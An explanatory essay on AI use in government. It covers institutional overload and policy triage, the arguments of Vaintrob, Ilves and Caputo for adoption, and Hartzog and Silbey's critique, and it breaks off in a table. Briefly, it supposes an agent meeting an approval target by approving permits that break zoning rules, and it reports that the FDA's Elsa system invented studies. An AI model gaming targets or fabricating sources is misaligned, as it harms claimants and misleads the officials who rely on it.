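# AI-assisted governance, information overload and systemic risk

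## How institutions become overloaded and what AI tools are meant to do

AI-assisted governance is the use of artificial intelligence by governments and other large organisations in routine work, such as reading and sorting incoming information, drafting replies and rules, and advising the officials who make decisions. Its supporters usually offer it as a remedy for information overload, which occurs when an institution receives more demands and information than it can process with due care in the time it has.

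England's Environment Agency, which polices pollution, issues permits and manages flood risk, is a well-documented case of such overload. In November 2021 it reported internally that it could no longer carry out all its tasks. Ministers had added to its duties for years, and Brexit had brought it work that European bodies used to do, while its budget shrank. Managers set up an "incident triage project" under which staff would not follow up reports of low-impact pollution and would concentrate on the serious ones. Officers objected that they usually could not tell how serious an incident was until somebody had gone to look.

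*The United Kingdom*, a chapter in Knill, Steinebach and Zink's (2025) book on overloaded agencies, describes the wider decline. Between 2018 and 2023, the agency's inspections of businesses licensed to abstract water fell from 4,539 to 2,303. It also went from assessing the health of water bodies every year to once every six years. Based on 2020 figures, the average English farm could expect an inspection once every 263 years. Fewer inspections also meant fewer findings, so the agency knew less and less about the pollution it was no longer pursuing.

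### Institutions as processors of information

Political scientists have long described government institutions as processors of information. In 1963, Karl Deutsch treated governing as a kind of steering that depends on the channels carrying information to decision-makers. In 1965, David Easton traced how a political system turns public demands into decisions. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, draws on both for a three-stage model. At the input stage, people send an institution demands and information by voting, petitioning, suing, commenting on draft rules or filling in forms. At the processing stage, the institution, which may be a legislature, a court or a benefits office, weighs and ranks these inputs and makes a decision. At the feedback stage, it tells the public what it has decided and why, clearly enough for people to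 contest the decision or act differently next time.

The model's users concede that it is a simplification, since much real work belongs to more than one stage. It is useful for showing how the stages affect each other. In the Environment Agency's case, a call about a dirty stream is input, the choice of which calls to follow up is processing, and a visible inspection or fine is feedback. Once the agency stopped responding to small incidents, people had less reason to report them, so weak feedback reduced the input. An agency in that position can look less busy while the streams get dirtier.

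The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so when information is plentiful, attention becomes scarce and an organisation has to ration it. An official who works seven hours a day and needs twenty minutes per file can read twenty-one files a day, so a twenty-second must either displace another or be skimmed. Simon concluded that a new computer or department relieves the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it passes on. A unit that condenses fifty reports into one page meets this test, but a unit that produces more than it takes in adds to the overload, even if its reports are good.

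An office can also have time to read everything and still lack a suitable response. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), addressed this problem in 1956 with his law of requisite variety. Ashby used "regulator" to mean anything that holds a result steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does with temperature. Under his law, a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter.

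If an inspectorate faces six kinds of pollution, each needing a different remedy, but has only three of those remedies, it can clean up only three kinds. Ashby's general version sets a lower bound on the number of different results. With D disturbances and R responses, that number cannot be less than D/R, provided that no single response brings two different disturbances to the same result. For the inspectorate, the minimum is 6/3 = 2 results, "clean" and "still dirty". For every incident to end clean, it must have six remedies or face fewer kinds of pollution.

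A new law often adds to D, because it makes an agency answerable for something it could previously ignore. Hiring more people with the same training adds attention but does not change R. Software that shortens files may have the same effect, since it could save an inspector an hour but leave her with the same three remedies.

### Overload before chatbots

In the 1970s, political scientists such as Anthony King and Richard Rose worried that voters' demands would make democratic governments stop functioning. Governments instead kept passing laws, and much of the strain shifted to the agencies that had to carry them out.

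This stock grows because governments add laws and programmes faster than they remove old ones, a process called policy accumulation. Politicians win credit for new measures, and the people who benefit from old ones fight to keep them. In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) put average growth between 1976 and 2020 at 662 per cent for environmental policy and 28.3 per cent for social policy across Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and the United Kingdom. Administrative resources in those countries stagnated at best, and in many cases shrank.

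The environmental figure is large largely because it measures growth from a low starting point, where even a few new laws produce a big percentage increase. *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities* (Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues, 2024) lists 50 things that environmental policy can target, from sulphur dioxide to endangered plants, and a dozen instruments (plus a residual category) that a government can use on them, from bans to subsidies. The size of a country's portfolio is the share of all possible pairs of target and instrument that its laws cover. If there were only two targets, cars and factories, and two instruments, a tax and an emission limit, a country that taxed both and limited neither would score 50 per cent. Portugal's laws covered 2 per cent of the possible environmental pairs in 1976 and 33 per cent in 2018.

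Individual laws have also grown longer. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues cite a count by Hurka, Haag and Kaplaner, who found that the average European Union legal act grew from 25 articles in the early 1990s to more than 75 in 2021, and from about 1,000 words to more than 4,000. The grid does not capture this growth, because a short law and a long one can fill the same cell.

Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues built a second score, for administrative capacity, to compare with the policy burden. It combines indicators of how impartial and meritocratic a country's administration is, how well the state collects taxes and how well it gathers statistics, plus one indicator for each policy sector. They put both scores on a common scale and divided portfolio size by capacity to get the "burden-capacity gap" for 21 mostly rich democracies from 1976 to 2018. The gap was smaller where the ministries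 that write policy are also responsible for its implementation, and where the agencies that implement policy have a say in writing it. A widening gap was generally associated with less effective policy.

This is a rough measure. National indicators of good administration are a poor guide to whether a particular office has enough inspectors. The grid also misses work that arrives without a new policy. Knill and colleagues point out that when the British government required unemployed people to attend weekly meetings, caseworkers' load rose substantially but the number of policies did not change. The measure therefore probably understates the burden.

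### Which agencies coped

An overloaded agency usually carries out some duties fully and delays, thins out or drops others, which Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational Policy Triage*, call policy triage. They judge its level by how often an agency makes such trade-offs and how much it gives up each time. Their earlier article, *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage* (Zink, Knill and Steinebach, 2024), sets out the scale. At the low end, an agency lets secondary work such as research or consultation slip. In the middle, key tasks are done late. At the high end, whole policies or core tasks go undone, or officials rubber-stamp permits and benefits they should have examined. One interviewee at Italy's institute for environmental research estimated that it neglected about 40 per cent of its tasks.

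The ratings rest mainly on interviews. *Supplementary Interview Methods* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2025) reports 157 interviews, conducted by telephone or video between April 2021 and August 2023. Seven researchers coded the answers independently. The invitation mentioned policy implementation but not workload, to avoid attracting the most overworked officials. About 600 people never replied, and only 12 of the interviews were British. *Overview of the Empirical Evidence* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2026) lists the resulting ratings for 38 organisations, which divide by country as follows.

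| Country | Low triage | Medium triage | High triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Germany | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Ireland | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Italy | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Portugal | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Denmark coped while Portugal did not, so the country clearly matters. But triage also varies within Britain. The Environment Agency and the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most benefits, have high triage, while The Pensions Regulator and England's local authorities have low triage under the same governments. Britain also had the smallest stock of environmental policies of the six countries, so the number of rules cannot fully explain the differences.

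Knill and colleagues attribute the difference to three factors. First, politicians have much less reason to pay for inspectors when they can shift the blame for a failing policy. Second, agencies differ in their ability to obtain outside money and staff, which depends on their access to ministers and on whether any money is available. Third, some agencies work harder than others to absorb the load through reorganisation, overtime and improvisation, especially where staff share a sense of mission and believe in the policies.

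The Pensions Regulator does well on every count. Its narrow remit makes it hard for ministers to give it unrelated tasks, it controls some of its own revenue, and its reputation attracts skilled staff. Ministers, by contrast, use the Environment Agency as a public scapegoat, and it rarely wins extra money, though its staff still rally in emergencies. The agency coped earlier, in the late 1990s and the 2000s, when European water directives brought it resources along with a great deal of new work.

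Across the 38 organisations, the ratings fit the theory closely. It is hard for politicians to shift blame onto any of the twelve organisations with low triage, and easy to shift it onto all twelve with high triage. But this fit may overstate the support for the theory, because the same team rated both triage and its supposed causes. When the team's ratings of an agency changed, the two moved together. In the 2024 article, which covers 16 agencies and uses interviews from nearly the same period as the book, Germany's pension insurer has high triage and the worst mark on all three factors. In the book, it has medium triage and a better mark on each. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions went from medium triage in the article to high in the book, with a worse mark on every factor. Real change could produce this pattern, but so could raters who formed one overall impression of each agency.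 Some cases also fit the theory poorly. The Environment Agency, Denmark's municipal environmental offices and Ireland's city and county councils have identical marks on the three factors, yet only the Environment Agency has high triage.

Firmer evidence that new duties crowd out old ones comes from the United States. Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2024), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage*, studied the Acid Rain Program, a federal scheme to cut sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants. The Environmental Protection Agency introduced it in two phases. From 1995 it applied to 263 units at the largest and dirtiest plants, which created new work for six of the agency's ten regions. The other four regions took on their share of the work from 2000.

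The delay makes a difference-in-differences comparison possible. The researcher subtracts the change over time in regions still without the new work from the change in regions that have it, and treats the remainder as the effect of the new work. Kaplaner and colleagues did this for 4,338 industrial sites between 1990 and 2001, leaving out inspections that concerned only acid rain. Inspections at plants outside the programme fell in the regions with the new work. If the programme had no side effects, these inspections should have followed the same trend in both groups of regions.

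*Administrative overload and policy triage* (Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach, 2025), the published version, reports a significant reduction in inspections that survives checks against alternative explanations, including, in the earlier draft, a handover of enforcement to the states. It adds 28 interviews in Germany, Italy and Portugal, where triage was also a common response to overload. The method assumes that the two groups of regions would otherwise have followed parallel trends, which is open to doubt because one group had the dirtiest power plants. Fewer inspections also do not necessarily mean more pollution. Even so, the comparison isolates the effect of a new duty, which interviews cannot do.

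### Four jobs for AI tools

AI tools are meant to raise an institution's processing capacity, the number of cases it can handle in a given time at a given quality, without hiring. Most are decision support, which means that software does part of the reading or writing and a person formally decides. In *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, which makes an argument but has no data of its own, Lahlou (2025) suggests that summaries and filters could relieve overload, but also counts AI among its causes.

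AI tools condense, sort, draft and recommend. For example, a regulator that has received 5,000 comments on a draft rule could use them to summarize and sort the comments, draft replies and recommend changes to the rule.

Condensing helps at the input stage, where software reduces the comments to ten pages. This job meets Simon's test most clearly, as long as officials read the ten pages instead of the comments. But the summary loses detail. If one engineer has spotted a fatal flaw in the rule, her comment may appear only as part of a line about "technical concerns".

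Sorting software also helps at the input stage by grouping duplicates, sending misdirected letters to the right desk and putting urgent matters first. The Environment Agency handled its incidents in a similar way. Its officers objected that a ranking made before anyone has looked into a case can use only the information in the first report, and the same limit applies here.

Drafting mostly serves feedback, since most of what an office writes is letters, guidance and reasons for decisions, though officials also draft rules and internal papers during processing. Quick drafting can easily fail Simon's test because it saves the writer's time but can lengthen what everyone else has to read. Members of the public also have the same software for writing their own submissions.

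Recommending serves the processing stage. The software proposes an outcome, such as granting a permit or inspecting a site, and an official accepts or rejects it. This is the closest of the four jobs to the decision itself, so it matters a lot whether the official checks the proposal. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it (automation bias). Recommending is also the job most likely to help with Ashby's problem, because a recommendation can point an inspector to a remedy she did not know she could use.

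All four take place inside the agency. In Knill and colleagues' terms, they strengthen its own efforts to absorb the load but leave blame and budgets unchanged. The Italian ratings give a rough idea of how much such efforts help. Four Italian bodies, including the social security institute, combine strong internal effort with low marks on blame and resources, and their triage is medium. Three others have equally low marks on blame and resources but make less internal effort, and their triage is high. Software may achieve more than tired staff working overtime can, but a finance ministry may also treat the time saved as a reason to cut the budget.

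### Systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that a set of connected institutions fails together. The term is familiar from banking, where the collapse of one bank can bring down others that lent to it.

An ordinary error affects only one case. If a benefits office's software misreads a payslip and an official signs the refusal, the claimant can appeal, and the office pays once a tribunal has checked the payslip. But if forty offices use the same software and it misreads every payslip in that format, all forty refuse the same sort of claimant in the same week. This is correlated error, in which different offices make the same mistake on the same kind of case. The tribunal has staff for only a fraction of the appeals, and the backlog delays its other cases, including some that other offices need decided before they can act. This is a cascading failure, in which trouble in one part of a system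 causes trouble in the parts that depend on it. Each refusal is no worse than the single one was, but the tribunal no longer has the spare capacity to correct it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that failures of this kind need no faulty output. A single coherent submission that breaks no rule does an agency no harm, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but a million of them can be more than the agency is able to read. A developer who tests a model's answers one at a time will find nothing wrong. It is also hard to say who should fix the problem, because no single user or supplier caused it.

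Overload makes such failures more likely because overworked staff tend to put off checking. When the Environment Agency cut its routine inspections, it lost much of its ability to notice problems before they became emergencies. One inspector said nobody would go out to a site "unless there were dead fish floating everywhere".

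## The case that governments must adopt AI to keep up

England's Environment Agency fell behind because ministers added to its duties while its budget shrank. Supporters of faster AI adoption expect governments to fall behind for another reason: the companies and people they deal with will have powerful AI tools that governments lack. On this view, an agency that declines to use AI falls further behind every year, even if it does its work as well as before.

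### A widening gap

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US federal government must adopt AI to keep up. She wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI. She cites evidence that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense also accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that regulate companies.

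Vaintrob expects the gap to grow. Agencies struggle to hire technical staff, their computer systems are old, and they take a long time to buy software. Officials who experiment risk blame for failure and gain little from success. Companies that use AI well, by contrast, earn profits and experience that help them use more of it.

Even a constant delay can produce a growing gap. Suppose that companies' tools let them write 8 million pages this year and 16 million next year, while a regulator whose tools are always two years behind can read 2 million and then 4 million. The regulator reads a quarter of the pages each year, but the number it leaves unread grows from 6 million in the first year to 12 million in the second.

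If regulators cannot follow what companies are doing, the companies are left to regulate themselves. Vaintrob worries most about AI developers, because she thinks a company is more likely to release an uncontrollable model if no agency can enforce sensible rules. AI could also speed up economic and military events, leaving officials less time to understand a crisis before they must respond. She would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology use AI to test new models quickly, and the Securities and Exchange Commission use it to spot early signs of market manipulation. Agencies need time to train staff and change sensitive systems, so they cannot build this capacity once a crisis has begun. She also fears that groups with better AI could gain political power at the expense of democratic institutions.

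Finally, she argues that slow adoption now makes dangerous adoption more likely later. Pressure to automate will probably keep rising, and after a conspicuous failure an agency might rush to install AI without testing it. By then the models may be more capable and harder to supervise, and a few suppliers may dominate the market, which would weaken the government's bargaining position. An agency that starts early can make its mistakes on small projects.

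Vaintrob concedes that starting early could backfire if it makes officials complacent or eager for more automation than they can handle safely. She also warns of other risks from adoption. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could misuse its data or lock in their own policies. Agencies that depend on AI companies may supervise them less strictly. Automated military systems could escalate a conflict, and other countries might respond to American adoption by automating recklessly.

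She therefore rejects a general policy of speeding up or slowing down, and sorts specific measures by their effect on speed and safety.

| Effect of the measure | Examples from Vaintrob |
|---|---|
| Improves both speed and safety | Hire technical staff, simplify procurement, let one agency reuse another's approval of a product, modernise data systems |
| Mainly reduces risk | Test models before high-stakes use, keep backup systems and staff who can take over, separate the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it |
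| Mainly speeds up adoption | Help key agencies find good uses for AI, adapt advanced tools to government security rules, secure access to the best models in a crisis |

Vaintrob wants safeguards to be few and easy to follow, because an agency without spare staff will resort to policy triage and drop burdensome ones, particularly in a crisis. In case the government never catches up, she also recommends independent AI auditors outside government and standby teams of experts who could join it at short notice.

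Federal adoption has since accelerated. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) cites a government inventory for 2025 that lists 3,611 uses of AI, including 445 that agencies classed as "high-impact". Over the same period, the government was cutting its expert workforce. Agencies are thus gaining the speed that Vaintrob wanted while losing some of the in-house expertise that she argues makes speed safer.

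### Handing cases to agents

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin, describes what a government that had caught up might look like. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of Estonia, and his colleagues would use AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, in public services, internal casework, data management, crisis response, compliance checks, rule-making and procurement. They also discuss the leaders, staff and technology that such a government would need, and compare the change to the invention of the bureaucratic state in the nineteenth century.

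The idea has support in several governments. ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State* reports that a later version, which Ilves and Kilian presented in Tallinn in October 2025, covers twelve functions and had more than 20 contributors. One of them, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first vice prime minister, wrote that AI should be "the foundation of public administration", according to Defense One (2025).

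Ilves and colleagues start from the familiar complaint that government is slow. Some of their figures have weak sources. The finding that 94 per cent of British civil servants see inefficient processes comes from Appian, a company that sells automation software, and the claim that compliance costs the European Union up to 3.5 per cent of its GDP rests on a 2006 Commission paper. But they give a plausible reason why earlier software did not solve the problem. Conventional automation follows fixed steps, so it fails when a case needs judgement or when the facts are in scanned letters and handwritten notes. An AI agent can read such files, and officials can give it a goal without spelling out every step.

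In the building permit example, the agent reads the application, checks it against the rules and drafts the permit. It passes only the most complex or novel cases to an official. Its target is to approve 90 per cent of permits within ten days while strictly enforcing zoning and climate standards, and it adjusts its methods as it goes to meet that target. The two goals can conflict. If 15 out of 100 applications break the zoning rules, the agent can approve 90 only by approving at least five that break them. Whoever sets the target therefore has to say which goal takes priority, or count prompt refusals as successes too.

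The agent would handle a routine benefit claim in much the same way, deciding the claim, explaining the decision in plain language and flagging unusual cases. The target would be more than 97 per cent accuracy, which still allows almost 30,000 wrong decisions a year in a scheme with a million annual claims. Whether the agent would be an improvement depends on how many mistakes officials make now.

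Officials would handle exceptions, oversee the most important decisions and set the agents' targets. This goes beyond decision support, because no person would formally decide an ordinary case. Ilves and colleagues call the arrangement "human-on-the-loop", meaning that people supervise decisions they no longer make.

Agents would also change regulation. A company's compliance agent could continuously examine internal data and send the regulator a yes or no. That would pass Simon's test, since the regulator would receive one word instead of a long report, but the regulator would have to trust a program running inside the company. In rule-making, legislators would set broad goals and agents would adjust the detailed thresholds. A city might tell its agent to keep particulate pollution below the level that endangers health, at the lowest total cost.

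As safeguards, the white paper proposes that agencies log the reasoning behind every decision, let people contest or override high-risk ones, and publish error rates. A person or institution would be legally responsible for each agent. The paper leaves some hard questions open, such as when an agent's output becomes a binding official act, and whether people who insist on a human decision should have to wait longer or pay. Ilves and colleagues call their assumptions about reliability "relatively optimistic", and expect many AI projects to fail if organisations run them as they do today.

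### How much of this exists in Estonia

Estonia is a favourable place to test the proposal because it has already done much of the groundwork. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a page from the state's information system authority (RIA), lists an electronic identity for residents, a secure system for exchanging data between organisations, and a single state portal. RIA plans to add a platform that would let business software deal with government systems automatically, partly because Estonia's working-age population is shrinking and the state will have fewer people to recruit.

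Estonian agencies also make some decisions without direct human involvement. They did so without an explicit legal framework until June 2026, when the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passed one by 46 votes to 7. The law requires clear notice of how an automated procedure works, so that people know why they received a decision and how to challenge it. Its definition covers any technology and would include a simple program that pays a benefit whenever a birth appears in a register, so the fact that agencies automate decisions does not show that they use AI agents to make them.

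The sums and savings so far are modest. At the same sitting, the Riigikogu gave Eesti.ai, the national AI programme, €10.98 million, or about 0.06 per cent of the state's planned spending for 2026. It also approved a new database for drafting laws, which should save officials an estimated 1,855 working days a year, about the work of eight full-time staff.

Estonia has gone further in preparing for agents that act for citizens. In June, the government announced that an advisory board had agreed to the idea of digital identities for AI agents, with the prime minister's backing (Estonian Government, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). According to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026), the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would let a person register a code for an agent, so that authorities could check whom it was acting for. This resembles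 the white paper's demand for a responsible person behind every agent.

Estonia's government has narrowed its plan for registering AI agents. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government first planned to let companies register agents and let each person have several, but will begin with one agent per individual. Experts still warned that the scheme could create security risks and miss its goals.

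Even the older groundwork has large gaps. Estonia's data tracker, available since 2017, lets people see which state bodies have looked at their records. Agencies join voluntarily, and the tracker covers only 22 databases, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). The minister responsible says it has exposed several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. A bill the government approved in November would extend it to about 300 databases, including police databases.

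Austria is moving in the same direction. Its National Council voted in September 2026 to allow fully automated decisions and benefits paid without an application, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The government's models for such benefits include a family allowance that parents don't have to apply for. Ordinary software can often handle these payments because the state already has the necessary information.

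An agent that takes a building permit from application to decision would need identity checks, data exchange and a legal basis for automated decisions. Estonia has all three, but none of these Estonian or Austrian measures is such an agent, and Estonia does not yet offer evidence that one would work.

### Making government easier to understand

A faster government could still be one that nobody outside it understands. Caputo argues that AI could help with this too, by making agencies' work easier for courts, legislators and the public to follow. He wants to solve what he calls the "capability-accountability trap". A state needs experts to govern complicated technology, but the more it relies on them, the harder it is for anyone else to tell whether those experts are acting in the public interest.

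He traces the trap to the railways. In 1871, a locomotive ran into a stationary train at Revere, near Boston, and 29 passengers died. An investigation found that the company had broken no law. Courts and legislatures could not keep up with the industry, so states and then the federal government set up commissions of specialists. Judges now had to review decisions they could not evaluate. In a 1913 case about freight rates, the Supreme Court settled on accepting the federal commission's conclusions if the commission had enough evidence on record and had followed a fair procedure.

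In Caputo's account, when overseers could not judge the substance of agencies' decisions, American law repeatedly required agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information instead. Each requirement made particular decisions easier to review, but together they made government slower and harder to follow. He calls this burden a "scrutability tax", where scrutability means how easily outsiders can understand a decision and identify who is responsible for it.

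His example is a recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air. Changing one number took three years. The Environmental Protection Agency had to process 700,000 comments, and it wrote a 200-page preamble although the law requires a "concise general statement".

The Supreme Court has responded to this complexity by moving power to institutions that are easier to hold responsible. In 2024 it stopped judges from deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law, and in June 2026 it ended Congress's power to shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo agrees with the Court that government has become too hard to follow, but he thinks these rulings weaken expert agencies just as climate change, pandemics and advanced AI make them more necessary.

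He instead proposes making government decisions and records easier to understand. In rulemaking, an agency could use AI to process the comments, and a court could use it to find the assumptions behind the final rule. A judge reviewing the particle limit might ask AI which health studies the new number depends on, then read the relevant pages. Today she may do little more than confirm that the agency responded to its critics. In adjudication, where agencies decide individual cases, reviewers could search thousands of benefit decisions for similar claims with different outcomes. Congressional staff could ask questions about a long technical record without first finding an expert to explain it. Vaintrob suggests further tools for legislators, including systems that report waste or corruption to the relevant committee and software that checks whether a bill conflicts with existing law.

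Caputo would also change the law to cover agencies' own use of AI. An agency that used AI to decide benefit claims would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule, perhaps by treating irregular earnings differently, the agency would have to follow a legal procedure for the change. Courts would check that the agency had audited the system for quality, fairness and accuracy, and would no longer simply defer to the agency's expertise.

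Auditing an AI system could cost less than having people review every claim, because one audit can cover many decisions. A $1 million audit costs $1 per claim if the system decides a million claims and 50 cents if it decides two million, while the cost of human review stays roughly the same per claim. But an audit estimates how often the system is wrong and cannot show whether a particular claimant was refused by mistake. Claimants who are refused still need a way to appeal, so some of the cost of individual review remains.

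Better understanding would also do little to prevent deliberate obstruction. Caputo notes that affected parties have used litigation to make procedures more burdensome. A company that wants to delay a pollution limit may fully understand the rule, and could use the same AI tools to find more grounds for a lawsuit.

Caputo thinks agencies could build the basic version with current technology, after testing it in each field. He suggests more tentatively that researchers could verify that an AI system had relied only on legally relevant considerations, which would let courts return to judging the substance of decisions. He is unsure whether politicians would permit the new arrangement or whether agencies and courts could run it well.

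### What the case depends on

The case for adoption assumes that private use of AI is making companies harder to oversee. Vaintrob's evidence from job advertisements and surveys supports only part of this claim. It indicates how much companies and governments use AI, but a difference in use does not necessarily make oversight harder, because a regulator does not always need to match the abilities of the companies it regulates. For example, an inspector can test the water below a factory without knowing how to run the factory.

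AI tools must also raise an agency's processing capacity by more than AI adds to its work. Researchers can measure whether they do, and some governments have begun trials. Even a clear gain would matter only where the agency is held back by a shortage of processing capacity. Vaintrob acknowledges that polarisation, poor judgement and short-sighted incentives also weaken government, and Knill and colleagues found that agencies cope worse when politicians can easily avoid blame for failures. Adoption should therefore do more for a benefits office that works mainly from files than for an inspectorate that lacks the staff to visit streams.

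The claim that early adoption is safer is harder to test, because it concerns a future crisis. Researchers could compare systems that agencies built during past emergencies with ones they built without time pressure. They would also have to allow for the possibility that later models make fewer mistakes, which is an advantage of waiting.

Caputo's argument holds only if AI explanations are accurate. If a summary omits an assumption that a rule depends on, a judge may feel better informed but still miss a flaw in it. Researchers could test this by planting a faulty assumption in a long record and comparing how often reviewers find it with and without AI.

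The Agentic State proposal also depends on a value judgement. Ilves and colleagues want government to be "driven by outcomes, not process", but a person who loses a benefit may want an official to hear her case even if an AI agent would decide it just as accurately. Trials can measure the agent's error rate and the time it saves, but legislators and voters still have to decide how much a hearing is worth.

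## The case that AI weakens the institutions it is meant to relieve

A hearing lets a claimant tell her side. It also makes an official explain a rule to somebody it hurts, and sometimes the official concludes that the rule is wrong. Sceptics of AI in government think that institutions depend on such exchanges and that AI removes them. In their view, a benefits office could become faster with no loss of accuracy and still be a worse institution.

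### What institutions need from people

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, take this argument furthest. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They include facial recognition and automated decision-making software as well as chatbots.

In this argument, an institution is the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, as distinct from the courts and hospitals where people practise it. These norms last only while people inside and outside the field believe in them. That belief depends on a clear purpose and on a hierarchy in which everyone knows who decides and who answers for mistakes. It also depends on expertise that colleagues test and hand down, and on enough independence for professionals to use their judgement. Institutions must also be able to change, as the March of Dimes did.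 This American charity began by fighting polio and turned to birth defects and premature birth once the polio vaccine had succeeded.

Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI damages expertise whether its answers are right or wrong. If a tax office's software handles difficult returns correctly, junior inspectors get no practice with them, and in time the office has nobody who can teach new recruits. If the software makes mistakes, inspectors must spend time finding and fixing them, or the mistakes pass to other offices. Hartzog and Silbey call the loss of skill "inevitable", but they cite a survey of how much mental effort office workers reported putting in when using AI. Such reports cannot show that anyone's skills have declined, so the claim of lost skill is a forecast.

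AI can also cut deliberation short. An insurer that lets software choose which medical bills to pay has adopted a rule for rationing care, but a patient may learn only that her costs have gone up. Employees cannot question a rule they cannot see, or make an exception when it produces an absurd result, so the insurer may never learn that the rule is bad.

An institution that relies on AI may also lose the people who would refuse to follow a bad rule. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and disobeyed orders by not reporting an attack. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that software could replace such people, because it has no job to lose and no motive to challenge a superior. A developer could train a model to refuse certain orders, but would have to choose the grounds for refusal in advance.

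Their last charge is that AI isolates people. Staff who consult software instead of each other have fewer chances to learn how to disagree and still work together. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Of the recipients, 54 per cent thought the sender less creative and 42 per cent less trustworthy. This finding concerns bad AI output, and colleagues might react differently to good output.

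Better design could answer some of these complaints. Schmitz and Bryson propose that a named person stay accountable, that staff be able to verify that the system works, and that agencies keep AI out of tasks where it would undermine their legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that managers who need to save money or finish quickly will weaken such rules. The overloaded agencies that Knill and colleagues studied offer some support for this, since officials there rubber-stamped permits they should have examined. But the behaviour of hurried managers cannot establish Hartzog and Silbey's broader claim that AI would harm institutions "even in its most optimal deployments".

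### Unexplained decisions and the rule of law

Hartzog and Silbey's main legal example is an imaginary tax bill. The government tells a woman she owes $100,000 and that it will put a claim on her home until she pays. When she objects, officials say a new AI system found the debt. They do not know exactly how, but they assume the system is unbiased and makes no calculation errors. In a second example, a judge, relying on AI, imposes a much longer sentence than the prosecutor recommended.

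Hartzog and Silbey object that the state is using force without giving a reason, so its victims cannot hold anyone to account and other people cannot tell whether the same rule would apply to them. Some legal categories, such as whether an offender "takes responsibility", require a person to listen to a story and judge it.

The first two objections apply to any unexplained decision, including one by a human official. They would not apply to software that listed the undeclared payments behind a tax bill, so that the woman could check them against her bank statements. The objection about judgement is harder to answer, because a list of facts does not settle whether somebody is sorry.

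Some of the examples cited for this argument are real. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration reported that Elsa, an AI system the agency uses in approving drugs, had invented studies. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used AI to monitor federal employees and to combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart to protect privacy. The Elsa reports concern errors that better software might reduce. In DOGE's case, the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of political leaders who wanted to shrink the agencies anyway.

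Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, says Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work (abstract of his 2026 response, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*). A person who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between flawed AI advice and no advice. Similarly, a claimant's alternative to an AI decision may be one by an exhausted official who has not read her file.

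The law professor Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell in *Robby The Robot vs. The Little Platoons* (2026). He describes Perlman's approach as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He suggests that Hartzog and Silbey treat the threat as so catastrophic and irreversible that it justifies precautions before the evidence is complete. Horwitz sympathises with them but thinks institutions were declining before AI. In 2020, for example, reporters at the *New York Times* revolted against the editor of its separate opinion pages, and the publisher gave way. He compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire.

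The case for precaution depends on how hard the damage would be to undo. An agency can switch off a bad tool in a day, but if it has stopped hiring inspectors, it might need years to train new ones. That is a good reason to keep some staff doing the work by hand, but a weaker one to keep AI out of the agency altogether, especially if the agency is already losing inspectors for lack of money.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the paper in *How Generative AI is destroying society* but narrowed its claim. He wanted "Generative" added to the paper's title because he thinks the criticism applies to current approaches, not to every possible kind of AI.

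### Harm without a faulty output

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that a flood of acceptable submissions can overwhelm an agency, and argue that AI could also mislead officials about what those submissions mean. They imagine an agency that invites comments on a draft rule and verifies that every commenter is a real person. In the past, officials could treat a well-argued letter as a rough sign that its writer knew the subject and cared about it. Once everybody writes with AI, every letter is well argued, so even though none is fraudulent, officials can no longer tell whether a comment came from an engineer who spent a week on it or a neighbour who spent a minute.

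Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven ways AI could weaken institutions and sort them by how they relate to alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend.

| Relation to alignment | Ways in which institutions weaken |
|---|---|
| Persists however well-aligned the models are | Submissions overwhelm agencies; plausible content spreads faster than anyone can check it; citizens lose leverage as AI replaces their work |
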